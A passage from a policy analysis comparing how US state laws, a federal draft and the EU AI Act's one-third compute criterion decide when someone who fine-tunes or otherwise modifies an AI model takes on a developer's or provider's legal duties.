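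The bill left some of the accounting open. It used the "average market price of cloud compute", so a modifier with its own chips or a large discount could not claim a lower cost. But it did not specify which market's prices to average. Large cloud companies' list prices can be several times those of specialist firms, and a modifier near the threshold would have preferred the lower prices. The bill also required "the developer" to assess the cost reasonably, but for a fine-tune, that assessment determined whether the modifier was a developer.

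### Cumulative counting in three states

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group to draw up a new policy for the largest models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in 2025. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and lists what counts toward that total. It has no category of derivative models and no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

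New York's RAISE Act, as amended by S.8828, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 follow the same pattern. The Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds a compulsory audit by an independent third party. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the total includes the computing for the first training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 has the same sentence.

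The sentence is clearly meant to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by calling a later stage of training a separate project. Companies train their models in stages, and a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds 10^26, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model. The wording also removes the doubt about continued pretraining that existed under SB 1047, because a long run of it is surely a material modification, whether or not anyone would call it fine-tuning.

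### Whether a light fine-tune inherits the original computing

The sentence is much less clear when different companies carry out the two stages. Suppose a supermarket chain with $600 million in annual revenue downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The chain spends $500 fine-tuning the model to answer customers' questions, which adds about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.00025 percent of the original training compute. It is unclear whether the chain has then trained a frontier model.

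On one reading, the chain has trained a frontier model. The count includes "the original training run", and the law does not require the same company to have done it. A "preceding foundation model" could easily be another company's. The version the chain trained therefore has a total of slightly more than 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer", so a $500 customer-service project would subject the chain to the act's heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

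On the narrower reading, "the developer" is a single party throughout, and only that party's own stages count toward the total. The definition of a frontier developer supports this reading. The Illinois text defines one as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, and the supermarket chain used only a few hundred dollars' worth. The narrower reading also fits the law's purpose better, since a legislature worried about companies splitting up their own training had no need to regulate the chain.

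The narrow reading, however, counts only a modifier's own computing, so a company could spend about $90 million adding 9 × 10^25 operations to the same model without becoming a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on it at 3 × 10^25 operations. Compared with SB 1047's $30 million, the narrow reading raises the threshold for modifiers to about $100 million, while the broad reading lowers it to almost nothing. Neither is a good substitute for a threshold that legislators chose with modifiers in mind.

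Illinois legislators considered this problem. An amendment in the records of the Illinois General Assembly stated that the company that originally trained a frontier model was not the frontier developer of a version made by an "unaffiliated person". The person who made that version would be its developer, but only "if that person meets the requirements of this definition" with respect to the version. The first provision addresses the original developer's worry about other people's changes. The second leaves open whose computing counts toward the 10^26 threshold that the person must pass to meet the requirements. The later engrossed text keeps the definition but omits both provisions. Legislators may have thought them redundant or disliked their effect, and the omission doesn't show which.

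Lawyers' summaries do not settle the matter either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the threshold as "inclusive of the original training run" and later modifications, but omits the words "the developer applies". A modifier that relied on that sentence alone would probably conclude that all the compute from the original training run counts toward its own total. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, warns in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so the question also matters to companies based elsewhere.

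SB 53 mentions modified models in one other place. A frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This suggests that small changes were not meant to trigger new duties, but it doesn't help a company determine whether it is a frontier developer. If the supermarket chain is one, it could skip the report because its $500 change is surely not substantial, but it would still need the framework. This odd result counts against the broad reading.

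An official interpretation in California would probably carry weight elsewhere, because the other states followed California's wording closely. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements the act matters for AI policy across the United States and abroad. The state is already revising its approach, and the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

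### The dispute over a federal threshold

Congress may overtake the states with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that legislators circulated in June 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft adopted many provisions of the state laws but added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. That threshold would protect a small modifier with revenue below it, even if the original model's computing counted toward the modifier's total. It would not protect the supermarket chain if the chain's revenue was high enough.

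Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed the draft into a bill, which they introduced in July. U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and the states' method of counting, but it includes any "other substantial modification" where the states include other "material" modifications. The new wording might leave out some moderate changes, but both lists name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it does not help with the inheritance question. The bill still refers to what "the developer" does to "a preceding foundation model".

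In June, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, proposed a much lower threshold. Its framework for legislation would cover developers that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense.

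The framework has no rule on who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified. It would require developers to report a malicious and unauthorised modification of a covered model's weights, and to publish new documentation when they release a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one, but both duties concern a developer's own models. Whether a modifier is exempt depends mostly on the money conditions. A startup that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model would be exempt however the computing is counted, because it earns and spends too little, and so would the supermarket chain, because its revenue does not come from AI. Whether a company like Cursor is exempt would depend on its AI revenue, its research budget and whether the original developer's computing counts towards the 10^25 threshold.

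Anthropic's lobbyists then took a draft bill to Congress, and Politico reported on it on 16 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the June framework's ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and thinks it missed the central problems.

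Much of the criticism concerned oversight rather than computing. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the companies' outside evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. He also reported that both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI, including all three described above. If either passed, the federal definition would replace the states' definitions and any interpretations of them developed by then.

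David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the threshold itself in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", reproduced in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to the account of his 30 November remarks in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. He said the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while rich laboratories could absorb the expense.

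Sacks's objection is weaker against the June framework than it sounds. The framework would exempt any company that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research, however much computing it used. That covers nearly all startups and every independent developer. His best support is the word "eventually", because as computing gets cheaper and AI revenue grows, more companies will meet both the computing and money thresholds. A growing company would also have to prepare for the rules before they applied to it.

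Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, stated that most of the Claude models of 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, which is the strongest evidence here against a higher threshold. Sacks's figure could still be right, because a few of the largest models could be near 10^27 while most of a company's models are far smaller. McCandlish's statement also fits Crowell & Moring's observation that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today. But a threshold of 10^26 leaves out most of a leading developer's recent models, and one near 10^27 would leave out even more. Sacks measured the proposal against the most expensive models, which may not be the only ones capable of serious harm.

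### Derivatives of models below the line

Under SB 1047, the definition of a derivative and the threshold for modifiers both applied only if the original model was covered. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, it fell below the 10^26 threshold, so nothing made from it was a derivative and its developer had no duties towards any version. A modifier could then add 3.5 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of roughly $35 million, and nobody would be responsible for the result, because even the combined total of 9.5 × 10^25 would be below 10^26. The same run on a covered model would have made the modifier a developer.

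This gap looked tolerable in 2024, when legislators expected danger to increase with scale. If developers can now build leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the gap includes models at or near the frontier. For models in the gap, it doesn't matter whether a modified version belongs to the original developer or the modifier, because neither has any duties.

Kimi K2.5 supplied about a quarter of the total computing behind Cursor's Composer 2, so that total exceeds 10^26 operations only if Kimi K2.5 alone took more than 2.5 × 10^25. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule could have applied only if Kimi K2.5 had taken more than 10^26. On most plausible figures for Kimi K2.5, a threshold of 10^26 would cover neither Cursor nor Kimi K2.5's developer, even though Cursor's modifications accounted for about three-quarters of the computing.

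Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will have crossed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws would then cover more of the most expensive models, but they would still miss capable cheaper ones if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover many of those models, and it would make it far more important to settle whether a company that modifies a model inherits the original developer's computing. The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the states' threshold, so nobody who fine-tunes it lightly has to ask whose computing counts. With a threshold of 10^25, they would all be starting from a model above it. If they inherited Meta's computing, only the revenue and spending conditions would keep a company that had spent fifty cents on fine-tuning from having the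 duties of a frontier developer.

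## Significant change: the European Union's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act left much the same gap as the American laws. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, fall on the "provider". The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that these models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Act does not specify how much modification that takes, so a company that had fine-tuned someone else's model could not tell whether it had become a provider.

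The European Commission, which alone enforces these duties, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission said it would base its enforcement on them, so companies have a strong reason to follow them.

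### How a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission started from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. Similarly, a modifier becomes the provider of a modified AI model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of these most advanced models.

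Few companies could confidently judge whether their own changes to a model were significant, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion". A modifier counts as a provider if its training compute is more than a third of the original model's. California's short-lived 25 percent rule also used a share, but as the definition itself, whereas the Commission treats the share as a sign of significant change, which remains the test. In principle, a modifier could become a provider at a ratio of 5 percent, or show at 40 percent that nothing important had changed.

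A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed figure instead. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about $3.3 million of computing at 10^18 operations per dollar. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about $33,000. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

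These fallback figures are usually stricter than the rule they replace. Training a systemic-risk model normally takes more than 10^25 FLOP, so a third of the true figure is higher than the fallback. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and keeps the number secret. A modifier that spends $5 million on computing uses only 5 percent of the original training compute, but still exceeds the fallback figure. If the developer had published the number, the modifier could have spent about $33 million before reaching the threshold.

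### From a fixed threshold to a share

Three months earlier, the AI Office, which supervises these models, had proposed a different rule in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). It used a third of the threshold for classifying a model, rather than a third of the original model's compute. The proposed general-purpose threshold was then 10^22 FLOP, so a modifier would have taken on the ordinary duties after using about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

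The additional duties for systemic risk had a higher threshold. If the original model was already a systemic-risk model, these duties applied to a modifier that used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it was not, the AI Office added the modifier's compute to the original developer's, and the duties applied if the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. This second rule covered only modifiers that knew how much compute the original model had used or could reasonably be expected to know.

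The table compares the two versions, converting operations to dollars at the usual rate.

| Original model (FLOP) | April: ordinary duties | April: systemic-risk duties | July: one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters (7.2 × 10^23) | $3,000 | $9.3 million | $240,000 |
| A model just below the systemic-risk class (9 × 10^24) | $3,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters (3.8 × 10^25) | $3,000 | $3 million | $13 million |
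| A model at 10^26 | $3,000 | $3 million | $33 million |
| A model at 10^27 | $3,000 | $3 million | $333 million |

The threshold for ordinary duties rose at least tenfold for every original model above 10^23 FLOP, and nearly 4,000-fold for the largest Llama 3 model. The AI Office had expected few modifications to meet even the April threshold, which is surprising because $3,000 of computing could meet it. California had moved in the opposite direction, from a share to a fixed threshold.

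The Commission justified the change as equal treatment. Training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computing than training a small one, so modifiers of large models reach a fixed threshold with less data. A modifier could have trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 62 billion tokens before reaching 3 × 10^21 FLOP, but the 405-billion-parameter version on only 1.2 billion. Under the one-third rule, the limit for both is 5 trillion tokens, because Meta trained both on about 15 trillion.

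But this argument supports a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, whereas the one-third threshold also grows with the amount of original training data. The guidelines' annex includes a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and another with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. The first model is smaller, but a modifier can train it on 12 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, compared with 4 trillion for the second. Perhaps a model trained on more data takes more new data to change. The Commission did not make that argument, and it cited no experiment showing that significant change begins at around a third.

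The revision also removed the rule that added the two parties' compute together. If a modifier adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. The original developer never had to assess that risk, because its own model was below the threshold. The AI Office's April version would have required the modifier to assess it. Under the July criterion, the modifier's compute is only 22 percent of the original model's, less than one third, so the modifier does not appear to be a provider and there may be nobody to assess the risk. The Commission could still argue that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is a significant change in systemic risk.

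### What the modifier takes on

The ordinary duties are mostly paperwork. A provider must write technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, so a company that retrained Llama would document its own training and data but not Meta's. A modifier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't need the documentation or the representative, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

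The duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The modifier must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The open-source exemption no longer applies.

It is less clear whether these duties are also limited to the modification. In April the AI Office wrote that they were not, and that the modifier had to assess the whole model's systemic risk anew, using any available information about the original. The final guidelines omit that statement, and Recital 109 could be read as limiting these duties too. But an assessment confined to the change would make little sense, because the danger of fine-tuning a model on virology, for example, depends heavily on the capabilities it already had.

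When a modifier becomes the provider of a new model under the one-third rule, it becomes responsible for that model. The original developer remains the provider of the original model and keeps its duties for it.

### Changes by the original developer

The one-third rule applies only to changes made by someone other than the original developer. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the original developer later does to the model or has others do on its behalf. So a developer that doubled the training compute of its own model would still have the same model.

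This was also a change from April, when the AI Office proposed that a developer's own modifications could produce a "distinct model" if they passed the same fixed thresholds. Each distinct model would have needed its own documentation and, where relevant, its own risk assessment. The Commission abandoned the idea because developers work in overlapping stages. They merge the weights of several versions, for example, or train one model on another's outputs, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

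The one-third rule divides responsibility between two companies, so it isn't needed when a developer modifies its own model. The developer keeps all its duties. It must keep its documentation up to date, and the extra training counts towards the 10^25 threshold. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use.

Fine-tuning services are a borderline case, because the customer chooses the data but the company keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who had made the modification, and it suggested that control of the weights may be an important factor. If so, a model that a customer fine-tunes through OpenAI's service could still be OpenAI's model, however much training the customer pays for. Responsibility would then fall on the company, which can inspect the data and withdraw access.

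### Three modifications worked through

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4. The company writes its own instructions for the model and connects it to customers' documents, but does no training, so its modification ratio is zero. It was unsure whether selling the chatbots under its own brand made it a provider of a general-purpose model. It concluded that it was not one, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway.

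Actual fine-tuning would probably have made no difference. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 100 million tokens of a company's own documents takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 0.001 percent of the compute used to train the original model, and costs about $5.

Suppose a modifier trains the largest Llama 3 with a further 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $12 million. The ratio is just under 32 percent, below the one-third threshold, so the criterion does not make the modifier a provider. Had the company used the same amount of computing to train a model from scratch, the Act would have presumed that the model carried systemic risk. The company avoids the heaviest duties in this part of the Act because it modified a larger existing model instead.

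The modifier's compute may actually exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent. If the true figure were 30 percent higher than the estimate, the modifier would have used about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 41 percent of Meta's total.

Suppose a modifier plans to add 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a systemic-risk model trained with 10^26. The ratio is 40 percent, so the modifier becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts, since companies plan runs of this size well in advance. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it cannot use its safeguards as proof, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still has the risk they are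 meant to control. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

Cursor's Composer 2 has a modification ratio of about 3, well above the one-third threshold. Whether Cursor has provider duties in Europe depends partly on whether a coding model is general-purpose. In April, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not be general-purpose. The final guidelines drop that example and count code as text, though they still exclude models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

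### An unsafe model below the line

The fifty-cent fine-tune of the largest Llama 3 is the harder case if it stops the model from refusing to help with weapons. It falls far below the one-third threshold, but the European Commission could still argue that the modifier is a provider, because the real test is significant change and the systemic risk has arguably changed a great deal. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. A modifier who read that would reasonably conclude that a tiny fine-tune carried no duties.

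Many makers of unsafe variants would be outside the Act's provider duties in any case. Under the Act, a model reaches the market when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. This covers a company that gives away a modified model to attract customers, but probably not a hobbyist who posts one anonymously.

The original developer's obligations depend on the class of its model. The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, including reasonably foreseeable harm that spreads through the products and models others build on it. The Commission defended the one-third rule partly by arguing that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that a developer may have to foresee the effects of some smaller ones. Removing a model's refusals is cheap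 and well known, so a serious risk assessment probably has to include it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, sets out what such an assessment involves.

The developer of a smaller model, such as one trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, must document it, deal with copyright and summarise its training data, but need not test what happens when someone removes its safeguards. If a modifier then removes them for a few dollars, neither the modifier nor the developer has a duty under these rules to assess or reduce the danger. The Act's drafters presumably judged that models of that size could not cause systemic harm.

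The Act could have imposed more duties on original developers. Williams and colleagues list possible duties to monitor how others modify a model, to cut off modifiers who break the rules, and to prevent fine-tuning above a set amount of compute. Most of these require continuing control over the model, so they suit a fine-tuning service much better than downloadable weights.

Separate rules cover AI systems, the products that people build around models. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, may become the system's provider without training anything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that such a change can also affect the original provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that the Act, as since amended, requires the original provider to cooperate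 with the new one. These rules depend on how a product is used, so they do little about a model whose maker only publishes the weights.

Courts may also assign liability for actual damage, a question the guidelines do not cover. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a copy of the original model and testing whether it produces the same harmful output. If it does not, they consider it reasonable to blame the modifier. The test works well when fine-tuning introduces an error, such as a false accusation in the new training data, but badly when fine-tuning removes safeguards. In that case, the original model would pass by refusing to answer, even if all the dangerous knowledge came from its own training.

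### Criticism from lawyers and researchers

The Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". In April the AI Office went further, saying it assumed that no third-party modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. This assumption is difficult to accept if removing safeguards counts, since researchers had already shown that fine-tuning could remove them cheaply, but it is more plausible if the AI Office meant only changes that add new abilities.

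Critics mainly object that compute does not reliably measure how a modification affects a model's behaviour or risk. Endal and colleagues, who advise or run businesses that use AI, argue that the criterion misses risky changes that use little compute and that modifiers may lack the figures to apply it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, add that extensive retraining may change a model's behaviour relatively little. The Commission's criterion could therefore impose duties on a harmless project and none on a dangerous one. Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but combine it with a check for new or greater risks.

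Koen Holtman and Ze Shen Chin raised a more basic problem in 2025. As Sun and colleagues, who include Chin, explain, the guidelines set a threshold for modifying a model without clearly defining what a model is, so it is uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all. Suppose a developer releases weights with a filter that blocks dangerous answers and calls the whole package a model, and someone then deletes the filter. If the package is the model, that person has modified it without using any training compute. Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained weights and architecture, so under their definition only the surrounding system has changed. Holtman and Chin propose that each developer state in its documentation exactly what counts as part of its model.

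Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that developers could reduce uncertainty with a licence that makes anyone who releases a modified model under their own name its provider. But the firm warns that adding such terms may endanger the open-source exemption, which requires that people be free to modify and redistribute the model. The Commission does allow developers to keep the exemption while placing proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, although the people most likely to make an unsafe variant are also the least likely to obey a licence.

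### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's main enforcement powers began a year later. It can demand information from a provider, test its models, require it to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers enforce providers' duties, the Commission would have to establish that a modifier had become a provider before using them against it.

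Such modifiers would be difficult to find because the system relies on companies to calculate their own ratios and come forward. Before the guidelines appeared, LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* predicted that the AI Office would lack the capacity to monitor large numbers of fine-tuners. It expected the office to concentrate on the leading developers and look further down the chain only after something had gone wrong. The one-third rule makes monitoring more manageable by excluding nearly all of those fine-tuners.

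Older models complicate enforcement further. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear how this deadline applies to someone who substantially modifies one of those models before then. A company that heavily retrained Llama 3 in 2026 might have to comply at once, even though Meta would have until August 2027 to finish the documentation the company would want to rely on.

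The one-third figure was still the Commission's guideline in March 2026, when Sun and colleagues discussed it. The Commission can amend or withdraw it without changing the Act, and has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience, enforcement cases, court rulings or technical developments require it. An American legislature would have to pass a new law to make a comparable change. The flexibility is useful because so little evidence supports the figure, but a company planning a training run of several months cannot be sure that the threshold will be the same when the run ends.

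## What counts as cost and work

The one-third rule and the American thresholds are all based on the number of arithmetic operations, and SB 1047 added a dollar figure for computing. But a company that trains a model also pays for researchers, data and experiments that never become a product. Including those expenses can change which of two companies counts as having done most of the work.

### Rival measures of work

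Suppose an original developer pretrains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a modifier adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The original developer performs two-thirds of the operations but pays less than half of the total cost, because reinforcement learning leaves much of each chip idle while the model generates its attempts token by token.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 percent, though its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning. At 25 percent for pretraining and 10 percent for reinforcement learning, on Nvidia H800 chips rented for $2.25 an hour, the original developer's run costs about $25 million and the modifier's about $32 million.

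Including spending on experiments can reverse the order again. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, and for 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The table assumes OpenAI's share for the original developer and MiniMax's for the modifier.

| Measure | Original developer | Modifier | Original developer's part |
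|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the training run | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 67 percent |
| Cost of the training run | $25 million | $32 million | 44 percent |
| Cost including experiments | $263 million | $140 million | 65 percent |

The last row is the least reliable because it uses company-wide averages with wide margins of error, and one experiment can benefit several models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and there is no obvious way to divide that sum among its products. The choice of measure can also change which of two models from the same company ranks higher. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, concluded that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 but probably more to develop.

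Data can matter more than either kind of computing. A modifier might pay specialists $200 per example for 10,000 worked examples of 1,000 tokens each, a total of $2 million. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 on them would take only 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $24 of computing, and a share test would count only that $24.

Staff time is an unreliable measure of work because a company can inflate it by hiring more people. Research is even harder to attribute. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders' publications, from rumours or by studying their models. If ideas learned this way counted as work, part of the work behind a company's model would have to be credited to its competitors.

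Some work doesn't change the weights. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chatbot application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. Their modification ratio could have been zero, but the court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had led it to produce the material.

### Why legislators count operations

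Computing has practical advantages over the other measures. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call compute thresholds simple and clean, though imprecise. The thresholds rely on scaling laws, the predictable link between computing and performance that Wiener cited for SB 1047. Developers have to reserve the computing in advance, so they know before a large run ends, and usually before it begins, whether it will cross a threshold, which is earlier than they could test the model's abilities.

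These are good reasons for using operations to decide which models deserve attention, but weaker ones for dividing responsibility between two companies. Scaling laws relate a model's total computing to its performance, but they don't show how much of a particular ability came from each company's share of the computing.

The count also excludes computing used to run the model after training, so a modifier can make a model more capable without adding to the total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing on each answer can match the effect of about 100 times more training.

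### Reinforcement learning as large as pretraining

Under existing tests, large-scale reinforcement learning is easy to classify as training but harder to measure. The state laws name it, SB 1047's definition of fine-tuning almost certainly included it, and the European Union also counts it as training.

Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to generate its attempts, which takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and then learn from them, which takes about 6. If the modifier trains on each attempt once, generation makes up roughly a quarter of the total operations.

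Counting that quarter can change whether a modification crosses a legal threshold. Suppose the original model took 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier uses 3 × 10^24 to update the weights and 10^24 to generate attempts. The modification ratio is 30 percent without the attempts, which is below Europe's one-third threshold, and 40 percent with them, which is above it. Recital 111 of the AI Act supports the higher figure, because it counts computing for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The American definitions refer to computing used to train or fine-tune the model, so it is less clear whether they include generating attempts.

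Training can also continue after release. Cursor's *Composer* page describes training a model on real users' interactions and releasing an improved version several times a day. A cumulative count would keep rising, and the model could cross a legal threshold between one version and the next, long after its developer should have written a safety protocol.

### Synthetic data

A modifier can also use one model to generate training text for another. Suppose the largest Llama 3 model generates a trillion tokens, and the modifier uses them to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter version. Generating the text takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the smaller model originally took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

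The modification ratio is 6.7 percent if only the fine-tuning counts and 119 percent if the writing counts too, in which case the modifier has done more than half of the work.

Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If the same method applies to the one-third criterion, this modifier becomes a provider. California's 25 percent test counted only the computing used for fine-tuning, so the modified model would probably have remained a derivative. SB 1047's later limit of 3 × 10^25 operations is far above either figure. The state laws do not list synthetic data among what counts towards 10^26 operations, though "other material modifications" might cover it.

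If writing the dataset counts as a cost, identical models can have different cost shares. A second modifier could download the finished dataset and perform the same fine-tuning, and its own computing would come to only 6.7 percent.

### Chains of modifiers

Successive modifiers can transform a model without any of them crossing a share threshold. Suppose each one adds 30 percent to the computing in the version it receives. After three modifiers, the total is 1.3^3, or 2.2 times the original, and the original developer has done 46 percent of the computing. After five, the total is 3.7 times the original, and the original developer's share is 27 percent.

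Under the one-third criterion, none of the five modifiers becomes a provider if each compares its own computing with that of the model it received. If each instead used the first model in the chain for comparison, the third modifier would become a provider, because its addition equals 51 percent of that model's computing.

California's 25 percent test would have ended derivative status at the first step. Its final rule counted only each modifier's own operations, with a limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model had taken 10^26 FLOP and each modifier had added 30 percent to the running total, the first would have reached the limit exactly and every later one would have exceeded it. If each had added 20 percent, the first three would have stayed below it.

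For such a chain, the cumulative state laws could either count earlier computing toward a modifier's total or count only what that modifier added. Starting from 4 × 10^25 operations, four modifications that each add 30 percent to the running total bring it to 1.1 × 10^26. If earlier computing counts, the fourth modifier has trained a frontier model, although it added only 2.6 × 10^25 operations itself. If it doesn't count, no developer in the chain has trained one.

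Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a general threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Their figure has a clearer derivation than California's 25 percent or Europe's one third. It starts from a published scaling law in which a model's test loss, its error in predicting unfamiliar text, falls as computing rises to the power of 0.15. They put the ordinary variation in that error at about 1 percent, so an improvement of 2 percent is large enough to detect reliably. The extra computing needed is:

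0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 percent

They round this up to 15. The calculation shows when more general training produces a measurable improvement, but not when a model becomes dangerous or who should be responsible for it. They acknowledge an exception, a technique that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original computing.

### Merged and expanded models

Merging combines two models by averaging their corresponding weights. It usually works only if the models have the same design and descend from the same model. For two versions of the largest Llama 3 model, the averaging takes less than a trillion operations, which would cost about a millionth of a dollar.

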